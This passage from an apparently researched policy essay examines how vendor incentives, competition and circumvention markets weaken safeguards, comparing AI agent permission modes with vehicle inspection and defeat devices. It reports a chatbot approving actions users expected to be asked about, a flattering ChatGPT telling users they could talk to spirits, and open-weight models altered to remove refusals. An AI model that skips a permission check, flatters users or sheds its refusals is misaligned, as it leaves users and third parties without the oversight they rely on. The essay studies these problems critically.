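A vendor can also leave a safeguard in place but design it so that users disable it themselves. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into a choice they would not make if it were presented fairly. A permission dialog might have a bright "Allow" button next to a faint "Deny", or put "yes, and don't ask again" so close to "yes" that a careless click grants a standing permission. Defaults also matter, since most people never change them. A vendor can let users turn a protection off with one click and make them search through menus to turn it back on. It can also add a warning that mainly shifts blame to users. OpenAI's website had a small notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" while ChatGPT was telling some users that they could talk to spirits.

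Most of these designs also have innocent uses. For example, a developer who has approved the same harmless command forty times is glad to have a "don't ask again" button. Based on the definition, a vendor could tell innocent uses from harmful ones by explaining to users in plain words what their current setting lets the agent do, then offering the stricter and looser options with equal prominence and equal effort. If nearly everyone keeps their current setting, it is a fair convenience. If many switch, their original setting reflected the design rather than their preference. Only the vendor can easily run this experiment, but anyone can check whether the label matches what the agent does and whether withdrawing a permission is about as easy as granting it.

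Claude Code does fairly well on both. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists what each mode lets the agent do without asking, and users can change modes in either direction at any time. When Anthropic made the automatic reviewer the default, it told users who had set a different default that they might see a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. It is reasonable to ask once and make it easy to decline, but not to ask again every week.

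The bypass mode is a less comfortable case. The documentation recommends it for "Isolated containers and VMs only", sealed-off environments where a mistake can't spread. A quarter of interactive sessions start in this mode, and it seems unlikely that all of them run in such environments. The vendor keeps the customers who want no interruptions, and anyone who has an accident outside a sealed environment has ignored the instructions. This is hardly a trick, since the label is accurate. Claude Code still asks before it deletes certain critical folders in this mode, but users can turn that prompt off too.

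Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, automatic review was off by default, and users could openly switch it on and off, though only for all tools at once. The Claude chatbot offered the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action without asking, such as creating an email draft. An unsent draft does little damage, but users who chose that setting would expect to be asked, and they could prevent such approvals only by blocking the tool altogether. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, users who gave a session access to a folder could not revoke it within that session. New sessions started without that access, but old ones kept it and remained in the app's history.

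In chat mode, ChatGPT asked users to approve every action that needed permission, and they could not approve any in advance. In agent mode, which gives the model a browser on a remote computer, Michael and Roesner found no permission settings, and the agent could open Gmail without the approval that chat mode required.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that "always allow" clicks steadily widened what agents could do, with no principled way of narrowing it again. They could only observe these products from outside, and the products keep changing. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would become the default in most Claude apps, so users now hear about a kind of review that the chatbot had been doing unannounced. The widening of permissions seems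 more likely to persist, and it needs no bad intent from the vendor. Users complain about a missing permission within seconds, while nobody notices an excessive one until something goes wrong.

However, users can still turn off a safeguard through a fair dialog when neither they nor the vendor want it, because the idea of a dark pattern concerns only how an interface treats the person using it. Suppose a developer reads a plain warning that bypass mode puts the homework of a few thousand students at risk, and chooses it anyway. The dialog contains no dark pattern, but the students are no safer.

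### Who inside the company objects?

An internal advocate is a person or team at the vendor with both the duty and the power to keep a safeguard working. OpenAI's Model Behavior team had the duty to judge the new model's tone, but it could not stop the release. At TikTok, if the complaint is right, an executive had the power but required that the safeguard barely affect use.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. They found little open hostility. Colleagues were friendly and said they wanted to help, until a recommendation threatened a launch date. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if that meant getting in the way of someone's product.

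An intern at a company that depended on user engagement was assigned to find proof that the company would lose more money without added friction than with it. He saw no such proof while he was there, and nobody had to prove that the frictionless version was safe. The hypothetical agent vendor above would face a similar demand, and it would need 48 million users in each group just to show that its prompt prevents accidents, before estimating their cost. The intern also had three bosses in three months, so he could not easily find out what earlier teams had tried. Another interviewee left his company because he expected to be the one who would have to blow the whistle, without protection.

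These interviews predate the spread of agents, but newer research describes something similar. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents. Of these, 22 said that reducing risks added to engineering costs, and 12 described a trade-off with the agent's performance. One said that the more you limit an agent's tools, the less valuable it becomes. Fifteen described risks as at least partly somebody else's responsibility. "I'm the tech guy," said one, who thought that anything he couldn't make reproducible was the organisation's responsibility. Another considered the agent just a tool, so if it worked badly, the office worker using it was to blame. A third had found a vulnerability in another team's component, but that team did not consider fixing it a priority.

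When no one advocates for a safeguard, everyone has a sensible reason in their day-to-day work to treat it as someone else's job. IBM had an AI ethics board and governance tools at the time, although the researchers did not assess how well these covered agents. The study covers a single company, and the three people who coded the interviews worked there.

IBM is probably not unusual. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, more than 120 of which reported that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Most of the studies rely on interviews, and people who do this work have an interest in saying that it needs more resources. The review also found real progress, with companies creating dedicated roles, writing mandatory checklists and in some cases making the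 documentation of model evaluations part of how they judge an employee's performance.

More staff and procedures don't necessarily bring more power. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compared four organisations with public commitments and established governance frameworks. None openly dismissed the principles, but ethics work was more visible than influential, especially when competitive pressure made deployment urgent.

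### What pulls the other way

Failures do hurt vendors, sometimes quickly. OpenAI's most vocal users hated the flattering update, and the company withdrew it within days. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued in August 2025, and by November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. GPT-5, the default model after GPT-4o, flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists who tested it with Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

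Pressure to increase use returned within weeks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o in February 2026, despite protests from people attached to it. According to Fortune (2026), only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model every day. OpenAI was willing to anger some devoted customers, but it risked very little revenue.

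Business buyers give vendors a steadier reason to keep controls. Some of the IBM developers prioritised certain risks, such as the exposure of personal data to outside tools, because clients kept raising them. Clients in regulated fields wanted a record of every step an agent took, and 11 of the 35 developers mentioned the consequences of breaking regulations. Deng and colleagues likewise found that work on explaining AI decisions gained support inside companies once customers visibly asked for it. Anthropic at first left the automatic reviewer optional for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to study the change. Administrators can also set the default for a whole organisation or disable the reviewer. But these buyers mainly want to protect their own data and legal position, so their demands help a third party only when a law or contract makes the buyer responsible for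 that person's loss.

Some vendors also spend their own money on safeguards. Anthropic brought in outside specialists to attack Claude Code's automatic reviewer before making it the default, and in August 2026 it stopped charging users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra computing the reviewer needs. But the reviewer also spares customers prompts they dislike, so the spending helps sales as well as safety. A vendor gives up more when it holds back a product that users already prefer. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to do that by blocking launches over behaviour problems even if the A/B tests look good. Outsiders can judge that promise only if the company tells them about a launch it stopped.

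## Does competition between vendors weaken safeguards?

A vendor that holds back a product its users prefer also risks losing them to a competitor. The effect of this risk on safeguards is hard to measure in software, but economists have measured it in vehicle inspection, where private testing stations compete for drivers who nearly all want a pass. In Chile, stations reject about half as many polluting cars after a new rival opens nearby. The same pressure probably acts on vendors of AI agents, but there is very little direct evidence of it.

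### The state, the station and the driver

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), an early version of a model published in 1986, Tirole described an organisation with three levels. A principal wants something done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. ("Agent" here means the person doing the work, not an AI.) Bennett and colleagues applied this model to emissions tests, with the state as the principal, the testing station as the supervisor, and the driver as the agent.

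In Tirole's main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer checks a sample. If the firm can see every payment between the two, it can get honest reports cheaply. It pays the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying, and it cuts the worker's pay for each faulty part. But if the worker can reward the engineer in secret, a worker who would lose 10 dollars for a faulty part can offer the engineer 5 dollars to overlook it, and both are 5 dollars better off. The engineer's reports then contain no information, however much the firm pays for them, and the firm would do better not to hire an engineer.

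The secret reward can be repair business rather than cash. New York fixes the price of a test, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere at the time of the study, but most stations there also repair cars. Drivers who failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year, and servicing and repairs for a typical sport utility vehicle cost more than $2,200 a year. Passing a dirty car therefore helps a station keep a customer worth far more than the test fee.

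In Tirole's model, the principal chooses the supervisor, but in New York and Chile drivers choose their own inspection station. Stations therefore compete for drivers, and a strict one can lose business even if nobody proposes a deal.

### A tiny effect in New York

Bennett and colleagues analyzed 28 million tests from 11,423 New York stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by just under 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 93 percent. That is roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that should fail.

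Many things could cause such a small difference, but it appears where competition would produce it. Some facilities test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and these did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Nor did stations with competitors nearby go easier on luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around. Nearly all of the effect came from cars built before 2001, which faced a looser version of the test that made a false pass easier to produce. The researchers caution that they can't call the result definitively causal, since stations choose where to open.

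They also conclude that new stations lead a "race to the bottom", but their figures support a narrower claim. A new station with no rival nearby passed almost 1 percentage point fewer cars than an established one. Each nearby rival narrowed that gap by 0.22 points, so new stations became more lenient than established ones only with five or more rivals within two blocks. The average station had 1.6. New stations therefore react more strongly to competition, unsurprisingly given that 40 percent of them close within a year, but most of them were not the most lenient stations.

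### A large effect in Chile

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) better isolates the effect of a rival. Chile's government decides how many inspection stations each area has and awards the right to run them by public tender. Between 2015 and 2024, it let new competitors into 13 areas outside Santiago. Each Chilean car keeps its licence plate for life, so the researchers could compare the same car at the same station before and after a rival opened. They used more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old.

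In Chile, a new rival raised the overall pass rate at existing inspection stations by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate on the emissions test rose from 90 percent to about 95 percent, which cut rejections in half. Pass rates began rising about six months before the rival opened, presumably because stations wanted to be known for easy passes by the time it did. Only about a fifth of the cars moved to a new station, and the pass rate rose about as much for those that stayed, so the possibility of losing customers was enough to raise pass rates. Chilean stations may not repair cars, sell parts or even advertise, so the increase happened without the repair business that tempts stations in New York. The estimates are smaller and less precise without an adjustment for each station's long-term trend, but two other statistical methods gave results similar to those of the main one.

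Most of the increase came when a monopoly ended, and a third or fourth station added much less. Barahona and colleagues use this to reconcile their result with the American ones. A New York station with no rival within two blocks may well have one half a mile away, so nearly every station in the data already faces competition. If most stations already pass too many cars, one more rival can hardly make them more lenient. They cite an older California study by Hubbard that also found only a small effect, a rise in the pass rate from 78.4 to 80.2 percent where a station shared its immediate postal area with a rival. But Hubbard also found that state officials rejected more than twice as many cars as private stations did, which suggests that leniency was widespread.

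The researchers tested this explanation by applying the New York method to Santiago, where ten firms compete. They found that nearby rivals had virtually no effect there either, even though many emissions readings in Chile cluster suspiciously just below the legal limit. A study that compares more competition with slightly less can therefore find almost no effect in a market where competition has already caused most of the harm it will cause.

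### Did the air get worse?

Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20 percent in the areas that gained a competitor. This is the weakest of the main results because it relies on only seven such areas, has wide margins of error, and fades towards zero after two years. The increase also looks too large. The researchers calculate that competition raises vehicle emissions by 31.3 percent in Santiago and 18.6 percent elsewhere, compared with having one station per area. Even with the Santiago figure, cars would have to produce nearly two thirds of all fine particles for the total to rise by 20 percent. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. Salas (2018), using eleven Chilean air monitors, found that pollution fell modestly when stations rejected more cars.

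Evidence from California, however, suggests that a lenient station may do little harm by skipping repairs to newer cars, because those repairs hardly clean the air. In *Technology and the Effectiveness of Regulatory Programs Over Time* (2018, published in a journal in 2020), Sanders and Sandler asked whether air quality improves after failed cars are repaired and pass a second test. For cars from 1985 or earlier, a thousand such retests lowered carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides by about 7 percent of their usual variation. For newer cars, they found no effect large enough to matter. They did not study competition between stations.

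Lenient stations may explain part of the Californian result. When the state tested cars at random by the roadside in 2008, 19 percent of the older cars that had passed an official inspection within the past year failed. About half of these had first failed their official inspection and then supposedly been repaired. Sanders and Sandler also found that retests at low-quality stations did not improve air quality, even for the oldest cars. But for newer cars, retests made little difference even at good stations, so leniency can't be the whole explanation. Their method also compares pollution from day to day, so it misses any benefit from owners who maintain their cars because they know a test is coming.

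Accidents did not rise in Chile, although the pass rate on the safety part of the inspection also rose by about 5 points. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers learn about a worn brake even when the station passes the car, and then repair it or drive more carefully. Drivers have good reason to care about brakes but very little to care about exhaust fumes, which mostly reach other people. The accident result fits the general condition for when a user wants a safeguard gone, but doesn't prove it, because accidents have many causes and a small increase could have gone undetected.

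### Why two stations don't stay honest

Two stations in the same town could both test honestly and split the customers evenly. If both were lenient, they would attract no more cars between them and would put their licences at risk. Barahona and colleagues model the choice as a game, which the table below illustrates with invented numbers. A town has 1,000 cars, and a test costs 20 dollars. A lenient station faces an expected penalty of 6 dollars per car tested. If only one station is lenient, it attracts 700 cars. The other 300 drivers, whose cars would probably pass anyway, go to the honest station for the shorter queue.

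| Yearly earnings in dollars | Station B is honest | Station B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **Station A is honest** | A: 10,000; B: 10,000 | A: 6,000; B: 9,800 |
| **Station A is lenient** | A: 9,800; B: 6,000 | A: 7,000; B: 7,000 |

If B is honest, A earns 200 dollars more by being honest too. If B is lenient, A earns 1,000 dollars more by also being lenient. Both stations can therefore settle on either honesty or leniency. Because wrongly trusting B costs A five times as much as wrongly suspecting it, A should stay honest only if it is at least 83 percent sure that B will. If neither station is that sure of the other, both protect themselves by being lenient, and each earns 3,000 dollars less than if both were honest.

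Whatever the other station does, leniency is more profitable when the penalty is below about 5.70 dollars per car, and honesty is more profitable when it is above 8 dollars. In Chile, officials already visit each station about once a week without warning, and the ministry rotates them so that they don't grow friendly with the staff. But the ministry has ended only three concessions in ten years for issuing certificates without an inspection. Losing the concession is already the harshest punishment the researchers think the state could credibly impose, and leniency is hard to prove when every station in town has a similar pass rate.

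Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend giving each area to a single operator. In the example, one owner of both stations would earn 20,000 dollars by being honest and 14,000 by being lenient, because the drivers have nowhere else to go. Firms would still compete in the tender for the right to run the stations, as they already do in Ireland, Portugal and Spain. A monopoly might give worse service, though they found that competition didn't make stations cleaner or easier to use. It did shorten inspections by 26 percent, or about six and a half minutes, but some of that saving may have come from skipping checks. They value the time a driver would lose under a monopoly at about 3 dollars per inspection. The proposal assumes that monopolies are honest. An employee could still take bribes, and the study measures leniency only by comparison with monopoly stations, so it would miss any leniency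 common to all stations.

Another option is to keep several stations but assign each driver to one. Drivers who wanted a different station could swap with someone or pay a tax to switch. If swapping cost nothing, every station would keep the same number of customers however lenient it was, so it would gain nothing by cheating. The tax is easier to run, but it can't fully match the result of a monopoly. Officials told the researchers that restricting drivers' choice might be unconstitutional unless the state could show a clear public benefit. Researchers have tried a related idea with factory auditors in Gujarat, India.

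### What carries over to AI agents

Users of AI agents can switch vendors at least as easily as drivers can switch inspection stations. A developer can install a second coding agent in minutes, and after using both on the same project will notice within an hour which one interrupts more. Agent vendors also risk less by being lenient. A station that passes a dirty car breaks the law and can lose its licence, but a vendor that offers a bypass mode usually breaks no inspection rule, because no state has appointed it as an inspector. In the game above, the vendor's only penalty is its share of the damage when something goes wrong. If that share is small, leniency is the better choice whatever its rivals do.

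However, inspection stations have unusually few ways to compete. New York fixes the price, Chile caps it, and the procedure is the same everywhere, so stations can attract customers mainly by passing their vehicles. Agent vendors also compete on price and on how well their models work. A developer may tolerate more prompts from an agent that writes better code. Customers also pay for reliability, and a vendor whose agent deletes a user's files will lose that user.

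The accident results from Chile suggest that competition should do the most damage to safeguards that protect other people's data, such as the homework on Grigorev's course platform, because customers will rarely leave a vendor whose agent is careless with strangers' data. Safeguards that protect users' own work should suffer least, since users have a reason to replace a check that the vendor drops, for example by keeping backups.

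Competition on convenience can also lead a vendor to invent a better check. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents an automatic reviewer as a "middle path" between approving every step and skipping permissions altogether. The user sees a prompt only if the agent keeps attempting actions that the reviewer has blocked. The reviewer also caught far more of the planted commands than Anthropic's human testers did, so users got fewer interruptions and probably more protection. Vehicle inspection improved in a similar way when New York replaced tailpipe tests with a computer check that is quicker and harder to fake. But a regulator ordered that change, and the stations still found ways to compete on leniency.

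The Chilean remedy would make little sense for agents. Drivers lose almost nothing when one company has a monopoly on a standard 25-minute inspection, but a monopoly on coding agents would end competition over price and quality, which matters far more to users of agents than to drivers. In the model, a crowded market may also leave room for a strict vendor. With only two stations, an honest one loses many of its customers to a lenient rival. With many stations, the lenient ones mostly take customers from each other, and an honest station may do better by avoiding the penalty. A vendor that sells mainly to banks or hospitals might be in that position.

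### Are agent vendors matching each other?

Direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin. The clearest example of a customer citing a competitor is a post on Google's developer forum, *Zero-Approval "Fast Mode" for Iterative Agent*. It complains that Google's coding agent still asks for approval too often, even for simple commands, and is much slower than the 2026 "Autopilot" mode in VS Code, Microsoft's programming tool. It asks Google to add a fully automatic mode. The theory predicts this kind of pressure, but this is one request, and it doesn't show that Google acted on it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, called Anthropic's auto mode "famously requested". That shows user demand, but users may have wanted fewer prompts whether or not a competitor offered them.

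The products do look alike. wal.sh's *CLI Coding Agents* (2026) compares six command-line coding agents and lists a setting to skip all permissions for four of them, made by Anthropic, GitHub (owned by Microsoft), Google and OpenAI. A fifth can reach nearly the same result through its list of allowed tools. Google and OpenAI both called the setting "yolo" ("you only live once"), although Google's version was already being phased out. One vendor may have copied another, or all of them may have heard the same complaint from the same developers. Michael and Roesner's tests of permission settings also found that agent products still differed in mid-2026.

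To show that competition caused the loosening, researchers would need something like Chile's entry dates. They could check whether a vendor relaxes its defaults shortly before or after a rival does, and whether it relaxes them more for customers who can easily leave than for those on long contracts. Vendors could answer more directly, since they know which rivals their departing customers name and what their product teams wrote when they changed a default.

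Even a careful study might find little effect. At least six vendors already sell command-line coding agents, so the market is more like Santiago than a Chilean town with one station. If safeguards loosened mostly when the first few rivals entered, a seventh would change almost nothing. A researcher who looked only at recent launches then couldn't distinguish this market from one where competition had never mattered.

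## How do markets for defeating safeguards work?

If a vendor keeps a safeguard that its customers dislike, somebody else can sell them a way around it. A circumvention market is the trade in products and services meant to defeat a safeguard, and Tesla drivers had one by 2018. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers the car while the driver supervises, and early versions allowed a lot of hands-free driving. From September 2016, it switched itself off if a driver ignored three warnings to hold the wheel, and later updates increased the alerts. A Californian firm then offered the Autopilot Buddy, a $199 steering wheel attachment that made the car register hands on the wheel when there were none. According to Mays's *Feds No Friend of Tesla-Tampering 'Autopilot Buddy' Device* (2018), the firm promised on its website to restore what Autopilot could do under older software.

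The firm called its product a "nag reduction device" and said it was for closed tracks only, not for hands-off driving. Car Throttle's *'Autopilot Cheat' Device Under Fire From NHTSA* could see little reason for anyone to need it on a track. One customer argued more convincingly that Autopilot went through its warnings and shut off even when his hands were on the wheel. False alarms like this bring in customers who are doing nothing dangerous, and they make the seller's story easier to believe.

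On 19 June 2018 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2018), announced that it had sent the firm a cease-and-desist letter, giving it until 29 June to certify that it had stopped all marketing, sales and distribution in the United States. *Device That Fools Tesla's Autopilot Is in Government's Crosshairs* (Fleishman, 2018) reported that by that afternoon the firm's website was taking orders only from abroad. Mays could still select delivery to a Chicago suburb, though he didn't place the order.

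Tesla said it supported the regulator. It had reason to, because accident investigators had named overreliance on automation as a factor in a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016. A market for defeating a safeguard needs a vendor in roughly this position, with too much to lose to loosen the safeguard itself.

### Belt alarms and diesel exhaust

Clips that silence a car's seat-belt alarm are cheaper and have a larger market. In late 2022, India's transport minister asked Amazon to stop selling them, according to Autocar India's *Centre stops Flipkart, Amazon from selling seat belt alarm stoppers* (2023). The following May, India's consumer protection authority ordered Amazon and four other online shops to remove them permanently. The five companies reported taking down about 13,118 listings, according to Autocar Professional's *Central Consumer Protection Authority orders 5 e-commerce giants* (2023).

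That figure counts listings rather than sales, so it gives only a rough idea of the trade. The authority also cited more than 16,000 people who died in 2021 because they weren't wearing a seat belt, but nobody knows how many of them had a clip in the buckle. Some sellers had presented the clips as bottle openers or cigarette lighters, which the authority's advisory treats as an unfair trade practice, according to Lexplosion's *Central Consumer Protection Authority directs e-commerce platforms*. The disguise also makes a ban harder to enforce, because a platform searching for the word "alarm" won't find a clip listed as a bottle opener.

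The best-documented market is for ways to disable the emission controls on diesel trucks. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimated that owners had stripped the controls from more than 550,000 of the heavier pickups in a decade, about 15 percent of those originally certified with controls. Over their lifetimes, the stripped trucks will emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, about a ton each. Stripping one truck has roughly the same effect on air quality as adding 16 trucks with working controls.

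The agency calculated its figure from the sales records of 26 companies, counting each copy of the disabling software as one truck. It could do this because the makers protect their product by locking each copy to a single vehicle, usually through its identification number. The agency stressed that the figure was not a national estimate. The count left out sellers the agency had not investigated and trucks whose owners had reprogrammed the engine but kept the filters, so the true number is probably higher.

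Truck owners buy these products to avoid the cost and time of maintaining emissions controls, or to get more power or better mileage. Many of the mechanics later convicted said they were helping people who couldn't afford repairs. That defence is more sympathetic than the claim that the products are for closed-track use, and it is no doubt true in some cases, but the exhaust is just as harmful to the people who breathe it.

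### Whom does the law bind?

US law treats safety equipment and emission controls differently. Section 30122 of Title 49 of the US Code forbids manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair shops from knowingly disabling a device installed in a vehicle to meet a federal safety standard. It does not forbid owners from disabling the same device themselves.

The rule fits the Autopilot Buddy badly. The seller shipped the device and the driver attached it, so the person who defeated the safeguard was usually someone the rule doesn't cover. Also, no federal standard in 2018 required the alert that tells drivers to hold the wheel. *Autopilot Buddy Reviewed By NHTSA, Gets Banned in U.S* reported that the regulator considered the device illegal, but the regulator's public notice didn't mention section 30122. Instead, the regulator argued more broadly that aftermarket devices are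 motor vehicle equipment, which it regulates.

The Clean Air Act closes both gaps. Its tampering clause applies to "any person" who knowingly removes or disables an emission control, including the owner. Another clause forbids making, selling, offering or installing a part if "a principal effect" is to defeat the controls and the person knows or should know that buyers will use it that way. A disclaimer therefore gives a seller little protection. A second, lawful function is no defense either, because defeating the controls need only be one of the part's principal effects.

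The government has mostly pursued sellers. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty was $4,819 for a private individual who tampered with a vehicle and $48,192 for a manufacturer or dealer. Finding individuals means inspecting trucks one at a time, while one company's sales records can cover thousands. The agency told state officials that it would focus on manufacturers and suppliers. It hoped the states would reduce demand, since many have their own laws against driving or selling a tampered vehicle.

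### The shop that only hosts the listing

Online marketplaces are even fewer than sellers, and they earn fees from the trade. In 2023 the US government sued eBay over hundreds of thousands of products, including defeat devices, pesticides and paint removers, but lost. *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay* (2025), by Sidley, a law firm that had once defended eBay in a related case, explains the ruling. The court found that eBay was not the seller of items other people listed, and that its part in the transactions was too small to count as causing the sales. It also found that eBay had immunity under Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. The government dropped its appeal in April 2025.

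A company that makes part of the product is in a weaker position. EZ Lynk sold a device that plugs into a vehicle, with a cloud service and an app through which owners could get engine software written by others. Some of that software disabled emission controls. EZ Lynk argued that it supplied a neutral connection, and the trial court granted it immunity. An appeals court reversed that decision in August 2025, as Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025) explains. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had shown its system to at least two makers of disabling software before launch, run a user forum with one of them and joined online discussions about removing the controls. If that is true, the company helped to create the unlawful software. The court ruled only on whether the case could go ahead, and the evidence may yet favour EZ Lynk.

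Platforms often give up such listings without a trial. In November 2023, San Francisco's city attorney wrote to Amazon, eBay, Etsy and Walmart about covers that hide licence plates from cameras. All four removed the listings or blocked them for Californian buyers, according to the city attorney's office in *Online marketplaces restrict sales of illegal license plate covers*. Presumably the covers earn a large retailer too little to be worth a dispute with a city. The Indian shops complied too. But someone in government has to keep asking, because sellers can post new listings for almost nothing.

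### The United States stops prosecuting

Enforcement against diesel defeat devices weakened sharply in 2025 and 2026. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling emission controls. In January 2026 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over defeat devices and start no new ones. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reported that the order could affect more than a dozen prosecutions and more than 20 investigations. The Environmental Protection Agency's head of enforcement gave his staff a matching order.

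The department relied on a defendant's argument on appeal that the Act does not require anyone to maintain a truck's onboard diagnostic software, so disabling it can only be a civil offence. The agency's career lawyers disagreed, arguing in an internal memo that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use as well as on the day of sale. No appeals court had ruled on the question when the order went out.

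Trump pardoned nine more people on 3 July 2026. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) lists their cases, which show what people in the trade earned and risked. Four of them were among the larger sellers.

| Seller | Scale of the trade | Fines and civil penalties | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Rudolf | Over 250,000 devices, 2014–2019 | $10 million, with his company | None |
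| Matt Geouge | Over 14,000 devices | $1.3 million | One year |
| Barry Pierce | $14 million revenue at one company, 2018 and part of 2019 | $1 million, with his businesses | Four months |
| Jonathan Achtemeier | $5 million gross profit, 2018–2021 | $25,000 | Four months |

Rudolf and his company paid about 40 dollars per device. A seller who expected a penalty of that size could add it to the price. Achtemeier's fine was half a percent of his firm's gross profit. Prison is harder to pass on to customers, but the Justice Department has withdrawn that threat. Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won't pursue jail time for diesel deleting* reports that the department says it will still seek civil penalties "when appropriate". At the 2020 maximum, Rudolf's company would have owed about 1.2 billion dollars for 250,000 devices. But the actual penalties were so far below the maximum that civil law alone looks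 like a weak deterrent, particularly since Geouge kept selling for years after a warning in 2015.

Another round of clemency on 3 December 2026 also included people convicted under the Clean Air Act, according to Scripps News' *Trump signs 63 pardons and commutations, including those for drug charges* (2026). Guillén notes that the federal campaign against these devices began during Trump's first term. Sellers deciding whether to enter the market now have to guess both this administration's policy and the next one's, and some may think the risk worth taking.

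The environmental agency has also proposed to weaken the safeguard itself. Modern diesel trucks need a fluid that helps the exhaust system break down nitrogen oxides, and the engine loses power if the fluid runs out. In July 2026 the agency proposed to end these forced power cuts, which Wolfe (2026), in *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*, called troublesome. Ending them would remove one reason to buy a defeat device, since drivers don't want their trucks to slow to a crawl on a motorway. It would also let owners stop buying the fluid without needing a device.

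Environmental groups opposing the plan argue in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that it leaves no real backstop. They calculate that if 2 percent of heavy trucks ran without the fluid, the country would emit an extra 2.4 to 4.3 million tons of nitrogen oxides by 2055. The 2 percent is an assumption chosen to show the scale, and the main uncertainty is how many owners would let the tank run dry. Whatever the true share, the circumvention market could shrink while pollution rose.

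### Copies that cost nothing

The closest AI equivalent of a diesel truck stripped of its emissions controls is an altered open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download and change it. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people remove the refusals and publish the altered versions. Bahrad Sokhansanj's 2025 study *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined more than 8,000 repositories of these altered models. In its tests, unmodified models complied with about 19 percent of unsafe requests on average, and altered ones with 80 percent.

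Here too, demand comes from people annoyed by the safeguard. Models sometimes refuse requests from novelists, security researchers and people with medical questions, who can avoid these refusals by using an altered model. So can someone who wants help with a crime, and the model's publisher can't distinguish that person from the other users.

Sellers of diesel defeat software can charge for it because they lock each copy to one vehicle. Most altered models have no lock and are free to download, so their publishers may have no revenue for a fine to take away. A cease-and-desist letter also achieves less against an altered model, because anyone who has downloaded it can upload it again. By contrast, when the maker of the Autopilot Buddy stopped shipping it, American drivers had to find another supplier.

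Distribution of altered models is still concentrated. Sokhansanj found that the top 5 percent of publishers accounted for more than 60 percent of downloads, so a hosting platform could make them harder to find by acting against a few accounts. That might deter casual users, but determined ones would probably get a copy elsewhere.

The law places few obligations on the people who make the alterations. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold is a sensible way to spare small developers the paperwork required of large ones, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a change is.

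### When the vendor supplies the bypass

Developers also share add-ons that automatically approve an agent's permission prompts. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count, but the market may be small because Claude Code and several rival agents already include a free bypass mode. The remaining demand comes mostly from customers whose vendor offers no such mode and employees whose company has switched it off.

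The absence of a circumvention market is therefore poor evidence that people accept a safeguard. Tesla drivers bought a gadget because Tesla offered no way to silence its warnings. If agent vendors withdrew their bypass modes, add-ons would probably multiply within days, and a regulator who counted add-ons would conclude that the problem had got worse. But some users would not bother to install one, so the number of agents running unchecked might well fall.

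Carmakers can't offer a bypass for equipment that the law requires, as an agent's vendor can for confirmations. Section 30122 and the Clean Air Act both apply to manufacturers. Volkswagen secretly programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests, and in 2017 it agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and another $1.5 billion in civil settlements. An agent's bypass mode isn't secret, unlike Volkswagen's software, and no comparable standard requires the confirmation that it skips.

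### Rules against removing labels

Labels on AI-generated media have led to a market for removing them and a law against that market. A label can be a visible mark or hidden data in the file. It is more a record than a barrier, and it mainly protects people who might be fooled, but the person who made the image often wants the label removed. OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 at the end of September 2025 with a visible watermark on the videos, and about a week later the news site 404 Media found several websites offering to remove it.

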